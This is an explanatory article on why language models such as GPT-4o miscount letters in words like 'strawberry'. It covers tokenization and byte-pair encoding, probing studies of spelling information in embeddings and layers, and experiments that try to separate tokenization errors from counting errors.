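# Letter-counting errors in language models: false beliefs or failures of ability?

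## How language models read words, and the strawberry error

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. In 2024, many of these models gave the wrong answer to the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" The common answer was "two", but the correct count is three, with one r in "straw" and two in "berry".

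The example spread through screenshots. In August 2024 the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) discussed a viral exchange from the social network Mastodon, in which ChatGPT answered "two" and repeated it when the user asked whether it was sure. The blogger got the same first answer from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT. By the end of the month Language Log (2024), in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, had gathered more such exchanges, along with coverage from TechCrunch and Inc. The example drew some of its attention because the press was reporting on an unreleased OpenAI project named Strawberry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined in by showing off the berries in his garden. In November Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* pointed readers to a satire in which OpenAI calls an emergency meeting about the missing r.

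Screenshots show that an error happens but not how often, since few people post a correct answer. Language Log's commenters got varying results. One was told "one" by the older GPT-3.5, and another found the right count among the alternative drafts that Google's Gemini displayed. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the number of r's in 7,790 English words. The model was wrong on 1,188 of them, about 15%, including strawberry.

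*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the most advanced models correctly answered the plain strawberry question, but slight variations still caused errors. Gemini, for example, failed when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper acknowledges that these failures were hand-picked. It also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. If they did, a correct answer of "three" is no longer much evidence of a general ability to count letters.

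### From letters to tokens

The usual explanation of the error starts with how a model receives text. A model computes with numbers, so a separate program called the tokenizer first converts the text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are often several letters long, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model receives only these numbers.

Numbering single letters would also work, but it would take much more computation, because a model produces its output one token at a time and runs a full round of computation for each. Conde and colleagues give the example of the reply "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which takes 6 predictions in GPT-4o's tokens and would take 25 letter by letter. Numbering whole words is impractical because, as Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents*, new names and technical terms keep appearing, and no list can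 hold them all. Subword tokenization is a compromise in which common words mostly get a token of their own and the tokenizer assembles rarer words from parts.

Most current models use a method called byte-pair encoding to decide which pieces go into the vocabulary. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of sample text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, work through a miniature case with the string "aaabdaaabac", which uses four different letters:

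| Round | New symbol | String afterwards | Length | Symbols in vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | none | aaabdaaabac | 11 | 4 |
| 1 | Z = aa | ZabdZabac | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | Y = ab | ZYdZYac | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | X = ZY | XdXac | 5 | 7 |

(In the second round "Za" is as frequent as "ab", and either choice would do.) The string is now less than half its original length, which is the purpose of the procedure. The original has seven a's, but only one appears in "XdXac". The other six are inside the two X's, and counting them requires knowing that X stands for "aaab". The tokenizer's list of merges contains that information, but the model doesn't receive the list.

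Real tokenizers run the same loop on far more text. They usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, because 256 byte values are enough to write any script or emoji. Developers choose the vocabulary size at which the loop stops. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and GPT-4o has roughly 200,000. Because the merges depend on frequency, the tokens need not match syllables or units of meaning. Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4o's vocabulary keeps "measurement" as a single token but splits "girlfriend" into "girl" and "friend" and "organizing" into "organ" and "izing".

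### How "strawberry" splits

Different models can split "strawberry" into different tokens. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, give GPT-4o's split as st / raw / berry. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* gives the older GPT-4's split as str / aw / berry, with the token numbers 496, 675 and 15717. The first r is in the second token for GPT-4o and the first token for GPT-4, while the other two are in "berry" for both models.

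Tokenizers commonly split the same text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) compared tokenizers on the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" and found that they split it into anywhere from 4 to 9 tokens. It also reports that small changes to a tokenizer within one family of models alter the splits even in simple sentences.

The split also depends on what comes before the word. Many tokens include the space before a word, so that every space doesn't need its own token, as Willison explains in a post on the tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT models. In his example from GPT-3's vocabulary, "The" at the start of a sentence is token 464, while "the" with a lowercase t and a space before it is token 262. Nothing in the numbers shows that these are the same word, and *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) cites earlier findings that models end up with unrelated representations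 for variants that differ only in capitalization.

For "strawberry" the space makes a large difference. The post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, on the forum LessWrong, lists the tokens that GPT-4o receives for the question "How many R's are in strawberry?". There are eight, and the seventh, number 101830, is the entire word together with the space before it. A commenter under the post adds two more cases, and the four versions compare as follows:

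| Text | Tokenizer | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| strawberry, no space before it | GPT-4 | 3: str / aw / berry |
| strawberry, no space before it | GPT-4o | 3: st / raw / berry |
| strawberry, after a space | GPT-4o | 1: the whole word |
| STRAWBERRY, after a space | GPT-4o | 4 |

When people type the question in the usual way, GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as one token, number 101830, rather than the three fragments that popular accounts tend to show. Quotation marks around the word can change the split. Those accounts are still right that the model doesn't receive individual letters, and the single token strengthens that point, if anything. The number doesn't show how the word is spelled, so any information GPT-4o has about its letters must come from training.

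### From tokens to an answer

A model first looks up each token number in a table. Each row holds one token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary. The values start out meaningless, and training adjusts them. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so words for fruit, for example, end up close together. Nobody enters a token's spelling in its row, but training may encode some of it there if the spelling helps to predict text.

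The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer is a round of computation that updates the list of numbers at every position in the text. Its attention mechanism brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward network transforms each position's list on its own. Barolo's example is the word "bank", which starts with the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in one about a deposit. After the last layer, the two lists are very different because each now includes information from its context. Models have from 12 layers to more than 100, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 126.

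After the last layer the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as an estimate of which token comes next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If C is the user's question and x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product of these single steps, which Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, set out in a slightly different notation:

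p(x₁, …, xₙ | C) = P(x₁ | C) × P(x₂ | C, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | C, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the question and on the part of the reply already written. Suppose the reply so far is "There are". The model assigns one probability to "two", another to "three", and small ones to thousands of other tokens. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same question gets the same answer each time. Most products instead pick a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, often after sharpening or flattening them with a setting called temperature. A model that gives "two" 70% and "three" 25% (invented figures) will then sometimes answer correctly, which may fully explain the mixed results among Language Log's commenters.

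The loop also explains why it matters when the number appears in the reply. Xu and Ma distinguish three forms of reply: the answer alone, reasoning followed by the answer, and the answer followed by an explanation. In a direct answer, the model writes out no letters or other intermediate steps, so any counting has to happen inside its layers before it produces the number. This is also true when an explanation follows the number, because "two" is by then part of the text that the model is continuing.

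A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps the model writes before its final answer. For strawberry, it might list the letters one by one, with a running total beside each r. Each step becomes part of the model's input on the next round, so the layers no longer have to do all the computation before the first number appears. Spelling a word out also changes the tokens. Byte-pair encoding keeps its starting symbols in the vocabulary (a, b, c and d are still there at the end of the small example above), and a letter that stands alone normally gets its own token. Once the model has written "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", its input contains three separate r's, whereas before it had only token 101830 for the whole word.

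Users can ask for such steps. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (Johnson and Hyland-Wood, 2024) describes another method, in which the user includes a worked example in the question for the model to follow. Developers can also train a model to reason before it replies, as OpenAI did with o1, which it announced in September 2024. Conde and colleagues note that o1 was apparently the project named Strawberry. A model may miscount the letters in a word when it answers directly but count them correctly with a chain of thought, so the meaning of any letter-counting result depends on which way the model answered.

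### Four diagnoses

The steps from text to answer don't determine what kind of mistake the wrong answer "two" is. It could be any of four kinds, all of which people also make.

- False belief: the model represents "strawberry" as having two r's and answers accordingly, like a man who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and tells his children so.
- Missing competence: the model has no ability to count the letters in a word, like a tourist who never learned the Greek alphabet and guesses at a street sign in Athens.
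- Failed performance despite competence: the model has the ability and something else gets in its way, like a good bookkeeper who botches a sum because a colleague is reading out other figures beside her.
- Malfunction: a part of the model fails to do what training shaped it to do, like the word-finding of a woman in the middle of a migraine, who asks for a fork when she wants a spoon.

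## What models learn about the letters inside their tokens

GPT-4o normally receives only a number for "strawberry", but it might still have learned how the word is spelled from its training text, just as people learn about many things they have never perceived by reading about them. A common explanation of the strawberry error is that a language model cannot know letters because it never sees them, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

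Researchers have disagreed about whether tokens carry enough information about their characters. *StringLLM* (2024) holds that they carry too little, and that models therefore lack a basic understanding of strings of text. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) showed through experiments that a model working with tokens is not "oblivious to the spelling of each token", although they had expected it to be.

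### Letters in the embeddings

Itzhak and Levy tested whether the embeddings of several models contain information about spelling by training a probe, a small classifier that learns to extract a given piece of information from a model's internal activity. Their probe received the embedding of one token and had to produce its letters in order. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens perfectly for a medium-sized GPT-2 and 31.8% for RoBERTa-Large, a model that learns by filling in missing words. When they gave the probe random numbers instead of embeddings, it spelled none of them correctly.

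Some of this success came from related words, since a probe trained on "dog" will easily get "dogs" right. Itzhak and Levy therefore excluded the 20 tokens most similar to each test token, and all other forms of the same word, from the training set. The scores fell to 16.5% and 17.7%, which is still about one token in six.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, gave probes an easier task, deciding whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate probe for each letter, using sets in which half the tokens contained it. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they reported an average F1 score of 93.7. F1 combines the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. Guessing scores about 50 here, and probes trained on random embeddings scored 48.4.

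The 93.7 is probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, argue that it covers only the letter z. Kaushal and Mahowald's own breakdown fits that reading, because it puts the most difficult vowels between 83 and 86. Sato and Sasano repeated the test over the whole alphabet. They also noticed that a long token is more likely than a short one to contain any given letter, so a probe can do fairly well just by estimating length. Their results, with and without a correction for this, are as follows (guessing gives 50%):

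| Model | Accuracy, lengths not matched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT-base-uncased | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| nanoGPT, trained by Sato and Sasano | 69.6% | 66.7% |

The corrected figures are still far too high for a model with no information about letters. But they only measure whether a probe can detect that a letter is present. A probe that answers "yes" for r in "strawberry" is right whether the word has one r or three.

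### How ordinary text teaches spelling

The LessWrong post *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J* calls this ability the "spelling miracle". Several ordinary features of text could explain it.

The most direct source of spelling information is text that spells words out, as when someone dictates a surname or writes "t h e" for emphasis. This puts a word's token next to the tokens of its letters. Kaushal and Mahowald reasoned that if this were the main source, the probe should do best on frequent words, which people spell out most often. They found, if anything, a slight tendency for it to do better on rarer words. Alphabetical word lists could also help, by placing words with the same first letter side by side. But in GPT-J the probe did only slightly better on first letters, detecting 95.2% of them compared with 94.5% of second letters.

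Kaushal and Mahowald put more weight on the many ways a tokenizer can split one word. With a space before it, "dictionary" is a single token for the GPT models they studied. Without the space it becomes d / ictionary, the plural after a space becomes diction / aries, and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes d / icion / ary. These tokens have unrelated ID numbers, but they appear in the same kinds of sentence. A model could learn each connection separately, but learning which letters each token contains would cover all of them, including splits that never occurred in training. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that in one sixth of the Pile, a large collection of training text, a long word such as "dictionary" appears in more than 200 different splits, counting its variants and misspellings.

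They tested the idea by training simple word embeddings on text with some of the words re-split at random. The probe's F1 score rose from 63.2 with the standard splits to 66.0 when they re-split 5% of the words, and fell to 62.3 with half re-split. That is a small effect in a very simple model. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried varied splits on full language models, and an earlier abstract of the paper reports that the models learned spelling-level detail this way.

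Grammar gives further clues. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens behave like adverbs can reasonably guess that they contain a y. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on grammatical categories alone, and the best reached an F1 score of 61.2, well below the score for the full embeddings. Meaning can help too, because words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" are related in meaning and start with the same two letters. To see how much depends on such patterns, Sato and Sasano trained a small model, nanoGPT, with whole words as tokens, and the probe scored 61.2%. When they gave every word a fixed random spelling, which kept grammar and sentence meaning intact but broke their link to spelling, the score fell to 50.0%.

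Sato and Sasano's most surprising result is that the tokenizer itself can reveal information about letters. They replaced every letter in a body of web text with a random one, which destroyed all the words. A model trained on this text should learn nothing about letters, and with whole words as tokens the probe scored 50.0%, as expected. With byte-pair encoding it scored 58.2%. The extra information comes from the tokenizer's list of merges. A pair of letters near the top of the list usually ends up inside one token, while a pair near the bottom is more often split between two. The tokens that tend to appear next to a given token therefore give clues about its letters. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokenizer whose merges they chose. The probe scored 62.4%, then 50.1% after they broke the pattern by swapping tokens at random.

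English spelling rules also provide clues across token boundaries. The sequence "tch", for instance, usually follows a short vowel, as in "catch". When Sato and Sasano cut normal English words into pieces of three letters (ent / erp / ris / e), the probe scored 50.1% on pieces that begin a word and 80.3% on pieces that follow another piece. A word that is a single token, as "strawberry" is for GPT-4o after a space, has no earlier piece to provide this clue. Long tokens such as "strawberry", which has ten letters, have a further disadvantage. In nanoGPT with its normal tokenizer, the probe scored 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters but 62.3% on tokens of seven or more.

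Rhymes and computer code are also plausible sources, though neither pair of researchers tested them. A poem that rhymes "berry" with "merry" gives some evidence that the two words end alike. But "berry" also rhymes with "very", which has only one r, so rhyme is a poor guide to double letters. Programming tutorials often show the results of operations on words, such as "warts" for "straw" reversed, which links a word to its exact letters. How much each source contributes in a large commercial model is unknown. Even for nanoGPT, Sato and Sasano could not rule out that word lists and written spelling rules in the training text contributed.

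### Letters in the later layers

Embeddings are only the starting point of the computation, and models can spell much better than a probe of the embeddings would suggest. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four open models a few examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then a new token of at least five letters to spell. The tokens were mostly whole words. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of them correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% correctly.

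Hiraoka and Inui then looked for the source of the letters. Probes of the embeddings identified the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the models, but did worse at each later position. In Amber, they did poorly even on the first letter. So the researchers also trained probes on the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on. To find the third letter of "token", for example, they ran the model on text ending in "token : t o" and tried to read "k" from the hidden state at the last position. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually dipped, and then rose sharply at what they call the "breakthrough" layer. In Llama 3 8B, this layer came a little before the halfway point. In three of the four models, it was also the layer with the most attention on the token being spelled. The model seems to have learned to go back to that token for each new letter rather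 than copy out a stored list.

High accuracy in the last layers is unsurprising, because they must contain the next letter if the model is about to write it. While spelling out a word, the model also has the earlier letters in its input. After "s t r a w b e r", the next letter is fairly easy to predict from those eight letters alone. The model doesn't have these spelled-out letters to work from when it answers a question about letters directly.

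In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) measured what is available at that earlier stage. They took the hidden state at the last token of a string from every layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, to predict how often each character occurs in the string. The strings were normal words, words with typos, random letters, or special symbols. As a control, they trained the same probes on shuffled answers, which gave an F1 score of about 0.16 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for all four types.

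The real probes did substantially better. Their scores were low at the embeddings, because the last token had not yet combined with the tokens before it, and climbed steeply within the first two or three layers. They then levelled off or fell slightly until about layer 20, after which they rose again for typos, random letters and symbols but stayed level for normal words. Throughout, the probes recovered more from normal words and symbols than from typos, and least from random letters. The higher scores for normal words are consistent with the model having learned the letters of familiar words in training. But unfamiliar strings also tend to split into more tokens, so the last position has to combine information from more of them, which could explain part of the gap. Probes like these also can't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

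### Why letter skills come late in training

Tasks with letters remain surprisingly hard for models, given how much they learn about spelling. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because people rarely write down which letters a word contains, since any reader can see them. The paper compares this to common-sense facts, which people also leave out because everyone knows them.

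They put the argument in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the tokens around a word and C the word's letters in order. Then

I(X; C) = E[ log ( p(x, c) / ( p(x) p(c) ) ) ]

where E is the average over a body of text. The value is zero if context and spelling are independent. Cosma and colleagues hold that in ordinary text it is close to zero, even though the word itself fixes its spelling completely.

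This claim is too strong if taken literally. They assume that a word and its spelling determine each other, which would mean that the context carries exactly as much information about the spelling as about the word. Context often carries a lot of information about the word, since language models could not predict text otherwise. After "a bowl of cream and", "strawberries" is far more likely than "carburettors", and so its letters are more likely too. Ordinary text has little of the specific evidence that links a token's number to its letters, though Sato and Sasano's results show that it has some.

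Training may also give a model little reason to learn exact spelling. Before training a RoBERTa-Large model on Wikipedia, Itzhak and Levy added spelling information to its embeddings, from which a probe could then spell 93.5% of unseen tokens perfectly. Within 1,000 training steps, the model predicted missing words no better than one that started from random embeddings.

To study how letter skills develop, Cosma and colleagues trained small models on artificial text. The vocabulary contained single characters and between 256 and 32,768 random strings that served as words, all 4, 6 or 8 letters long. Each sentence had 16 of these words. The models learned 19 tasks. Seven involved only whole words, such as deleting a word or reversing the word order, and the other 12 involved letters. One letter task was to remove every instance of a letter, which the paper illustrates with a real sentence.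 Removing every r from "Strawberries are red and sweet." gives "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet." Other tasks were to reverse the letters, swap them, or capitalize every third one. None of the 19 tasks had a count as its answer. The tokenizer split altered words into single letters, so a model could learn which letters a token contained only by comparing many inputs and outputs.

The standard model had 10 million parameters and trained for 750,000 steps. It learned the whole-word tasks easily. On the letter tasks its accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then, in the settings where it learned them at all, rose suddenly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and with longer tokens. Cosma and colleagues also trained larger models, and with four-letter tokens the letter skills appeared at these steps:

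| Parameters | Vocabulary of 8,192 | Vocabulary of 16,384 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | not within 750,000 | not within 750,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

Doubling the vocabulary delayed the skills by 44% in the middle row and 36% in the bottom one. Developers have been moving to larger vocabularies, which encode the same text in fewer tokens, but these results suggest that one drawback is that models learn letter skills later.

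A small model could learn these tasks, but lacking direct access to the letters made them difficult. When Cosma and colleagues added a 1-million-parameter module that gave the model each token's letters directly, the 10-million-parameter version with the smaller vocabulary learned the letter skills by training step 77,000.

Cosma and colleagues explain the suddenness of the rise with percolation theory, which studies how networks become connected. Each token and each letter can be drawn as a dot, with a line from a token to a letter once the model has learned that the token contains it. At first the lines form separate clusters. Past a certain density, nearly all the dots join into one network, and on this theory the model then starts to generalize. The theory predicts that the threshold grows with √(|V| × K), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and K is the number of letters per token.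 When Cosma and colleagues rescaled their training curves by this quantity, the rises for different vocabularies lined up.

The scoring may also account for some of the suddenness. An output counted as correct only if it matched exactly, and reversing 16 four-letter words means getting 64 letters right. A model that gets each letter right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole task only about 4% of the time (0.95⁶⁴). At 99% per letter, it would succeed about 53% of the time, so steady progress on letters would look like a jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which less strict measures had the same turning points. Sato and Sasano's probe, which needs only partial information, improved gradually, from 61.4% at nanoGPT's first checkpoint to 66.7% at its last. The sudden and gradual improvements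 are compatible if a model has some information about letters early on but can use it reliably only much later.

Cosma and colleagues also ran the tasks on Wikipedia sentences, using the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, and the standard model never learned to handle letters in those tests. This can't be a limit on all models with such tokenizers, given what the probes found in GPT-2. The standard model was also thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial models and trained only on these tasks.

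### Spelling a word and counting its letters

Spelling a word is a different task from counting the letters in it. A model can spell a word one letter at a time, but to say how many r's the word contains without first writing out its letters, it needs information about every position at once. Hou and colleagues list the two as separate abilities, along with finding the letter at a given position and judging a token's length.

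Skill at one letter task doesn't always carry over to another. In Hou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 converted text into a letter-by-letter typing log correctly 90% of the time. It scored 0% when given a log of keystrokes and asked for the resulting text, a task that also requires keeping track of deletions. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 99% and 100% on the two tasks, respectively.

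Judging by the probes, a model probably has good information that "strawberry" starts with s and contains an r. The r's are the third, eighth and ninth letters of this long token, and Hiraoka and Inui found that embeddings carry less information about each later position they tested, up to the fifth. If that decline continues, a direct answer is most likely to miss the double r near the end. This remains a conjecture for GPT-4o, because OpenAI hasn't released the model's parameters and outside researchers can't probe it.

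## Whether tokenization or counting produces the wrong total

The number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits a word w into the tokens t₁ to tₖ, and let c(t) be the number of r's in a token t. Then

N(w) = c(t₁) + c(t₂) + … + c(tₖ)

For st / raw / berry, this gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. To get such totals right reliably, a model needs the correct value of c for every token and must add the values correctly. It may not do this in two separate steps, but any sound method must give the same sum. If the strawberry error comes from tokenization, the model lacks the values of c, whereas if it comes from counting, the model adds them incorrectly.

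The answer "two" is compatible with both:

| What goes wrong | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 + 1 + 2 | 3 |
| The double r in "berry" registers as a single r | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| The r in "raw" doesn't register | 0 + 0 + 2 | 2 |
| All values of c are right, but the sum leaves out "raw" | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| All values of c are right, but the model counts tokens with an r in them ("raw", "berry") | 1 + 1 | 2 |

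A model could also reach the right total and then write a different number.

GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes "strawberry" as a single token when a space precedes it, so the sum has only one term, c(strawberry) = 3. The model must either have learned this number as a fact about the token or work it out by counting, using what it has learned about the spelling.

One wrong answer can't tell these faults apart, so researchers have compared errors over many words and changed the tokens that models receive.

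### Two word tests from 2024

Xu and Ma drew 500 words at random from NLTK, a programming library for language processing. They asked nine models how often a given letter occurs in each word, whether a given string is part of it, how many letters it has, and how many different letters. They didn't ask for reasoning, although some replies may have included it. The models gave these percentages of correct answers:

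| Model | Letter occurrences | Substring (guessing gives 50%) | Word length | Different letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82.4 | 87.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| InternLM2 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 21.8 |
| Yi 1.5 | 46.6 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 1 | 41.2 | 50.8 | 26.0 | 4.4 |
| Phi 3 | 39.0 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 35.4 | 57.7 | 41.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3 | 34.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 57.8 |
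| Qwen 1.5 | 30.6 | 58.9 | 42.4 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 27.2 | 61.5 | 36.6 | 28.4 |

These scores are now out of date. They come from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and from open models that mostly had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The results in the first column are worse than they look, because Xu and Ma always asked about a letter that was in the word, and it occurred 1.22 times on average and never more than four times. "One" was therefore the right answer for between 78% and 93% of the words. A program that always answered "one" would have roughly matched GPT-4o and easily beaten the other eight models. Those eight must therefore have miscounted many letters that occur only once, which a missed double letter can't explain. Llama 3, for example, counted two a's in "confusable".

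Xu and Ma then tested the tokenization explanation by forcing the tokenizer to split the word in question into single letters, so that every c in the sum was 0 or 1. They left the rest of the question unchanged. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters didn't help every model. Xu and Ma concluded that subword tokenization isn't the cause.

The experiment shows that giving these models single letters was not enough to fix their answers, which suggests that they were also bad at counting. It doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause, because all nine models learned from text in which familiar words are almost never split into single-letter tokens, so they had little practice with such input. A model trained only on single letters might have learned to count them.

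A second experiment addressed the idea that models lack training on letters. Xu and Ma spelled out film reviews and short messages letter by letter and asked the models which sentiment or emotion the texts expressed. Accuracy dropped only slightly and stayed well above chance. They took this as evidence that models can reason about characters without much practice. But identifying sentiment requires less precision than counting letters. A model can probably classify a review if it recognizes "awful" and "boring" among the spelled-out words, while missing a single letter makes a count wrong.

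Fu and colleagues used a larger sample, testing eight models on 10,000 words. The models had to list every letter in each word with its count, and a word was marked wrong if any part of the list was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words. Four open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%, and Mixtral-8x7B did worst. The prompt included one solved example, "strawberry" with a count of three for r, so the results don't show how the models would have handled that word without help. As printed in the paper, the example leaves out the t.

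They then looked for properties of words that go together with errors. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation:

| Property of the word | GPT-4o | Range over the eight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How common the word is | −0.05 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| How common its tokens are, on average | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
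| Number of letters | 0.44 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Repeats of letters that occur in several tokens | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| Repeats of any letter | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last row uses the number of letters minus the number of different letters, which for "strawberry" is 10 − 8 = 2. Models miscounted when letters repeated, evidently not because a word was rare, and most could not correctly count letters that occur more than twice. They seldom gave a positive count for a letter that wasn't in the word. This fits the probing results on embeddings, which concern whether a letter is present, not how often it occurs.

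Fu and colleagues' best evidence against tokenization comes from letters that occur exactly twice in a word. If both occurrences are in the same token, the model needs information that the token contains the letter twice. If they are in different tokens, it only needs to detect the letter in each and add 1 + 1. The models detected single letters well, so if they lacked information about double letters, they should have made far more errors when both were in the same token. The error rates were similar, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is counting.

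That conclusion goes a little further than the comparison allows. In both cases the letters are inside longer tokens, so the result concerns how letters are distributed over tokens, not how well the models would count letters they receive one at a time. Fu and colleagues also mention a third possibility, that models favour the answers 0 and 1 because most letters occur in a word once or not at all. This habit would produce equal error rates in the two cases even if the models could add correctly. They also cite the low correlation with the number of tokens, but this is hard to interpret because words with more tokens usually have more letters too.

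### Changing the tokens

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They generated random strings of a's and b's and asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to count one of the letters. They wrote each string in four formats. In plain text, a tokenizer typically merges two to four neighbouring letters. A space between letters, or a comma and a space, separates the letters from each other, but a letter often shares its token with the separator. Quotation marks and commas around every letter give it a token entirely to itself. The model either answered directly or followed instructions to write down a running count after each letter. For the letter a, it gave these percentages of correct answers, each over 1,000 strings:

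| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, running count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Letter alone in its token | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On the shorter strings, separate tokens raised accuracy from 30.1% to 50.7%, and a running count raised it to 45.7%. Only the two together brought it close to 100%. This is roughly what the two-step analysis predicts. If identifying the letters and adding them up succeed or fail independently, accuracy with neither aid should be about 0.507 × 0.457 = 0.23, compared with the measured 0.30. For the letter b, the same calculation gives 0.28, compared with a measured 0.33. The small excess could come from lucky guesses and from errors that cancel out.

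The results for longer strings don't fit this simple product. Direct answers were poor in every format, with accuracy not far above the 3% to 4% that Zhang and colleagues expect from guessing. In plain text, keeping a running count lowered accuracy further. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to missing "token awareness", their term for information about a token's letters, or c in the notation above. A model that lacks information about how many a's are in the token "abaa" can't update its count correctly at that token, and the error stays in the total. Their analysis of the wrong answers on long strings supports this explanation. With plain text, every wrong answer was too low. When each letter had its own token, the errors went in both directions and most were small.

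Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, but its accuracy also depended on format. When it kept a running count on the longer strings, it was right 50.6% of the time in plain text and 91.4% with commas and spaces. It did slightly worse when the letters also had quotation marks, perhaps because that format made its written steps much longer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini counted rare letters more accurately than common ones, which has little to do with either side of the argument. In strings of 80 to 100 letters made up of z, b, r and e, it counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e 51.9% of the time, even with every letter in its own token. Fu and colleagues had also found more errors for common letters, probably because common letters repeat more often within words. In Zhang and colleagues' strings, however, all four letters appeared equally often on average. Zhang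 and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the embedding of a common letter contains more unrelated information, since "a", for instance, is also a word.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of letters per token by testing eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on English words and random strings of the same length. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces, so a token averaged 1.89 characters in the random strings and 3.17 in the English words. When a model does badly on nonsense, these smaller pieces are a possible cause, along with the one people tend to assume, which is that the model has never seen such text.

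Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons between the two kinds of input across all tasks, models and settings. Only 25 showed a statistically significant difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. Unfamiliarity would have made the random strings harder, but having fewer letters in each token could well have made them easier.

Their more detailed evidence is less convincing than the comparison between inputs of equal length. The counting task in *SyntaxBench* is to give the length of a string, not to count one letter's occurrences. Without reasoning or worked examples, the models' accuracy fell from 97.7% (43 of 44) for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. A typical error was to give "undeclared" 11 letters instead of 10, with the tokens unde / cl / ared. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to letters hidden in tokens. Yet letters are most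 hidden in single-token words, which the models almost always counted correctly. Words with more tokens are also longer, which alone could account for the decline. The models did better on the random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but the strings were probably shorter, because each of their tokens holds fewer letters.

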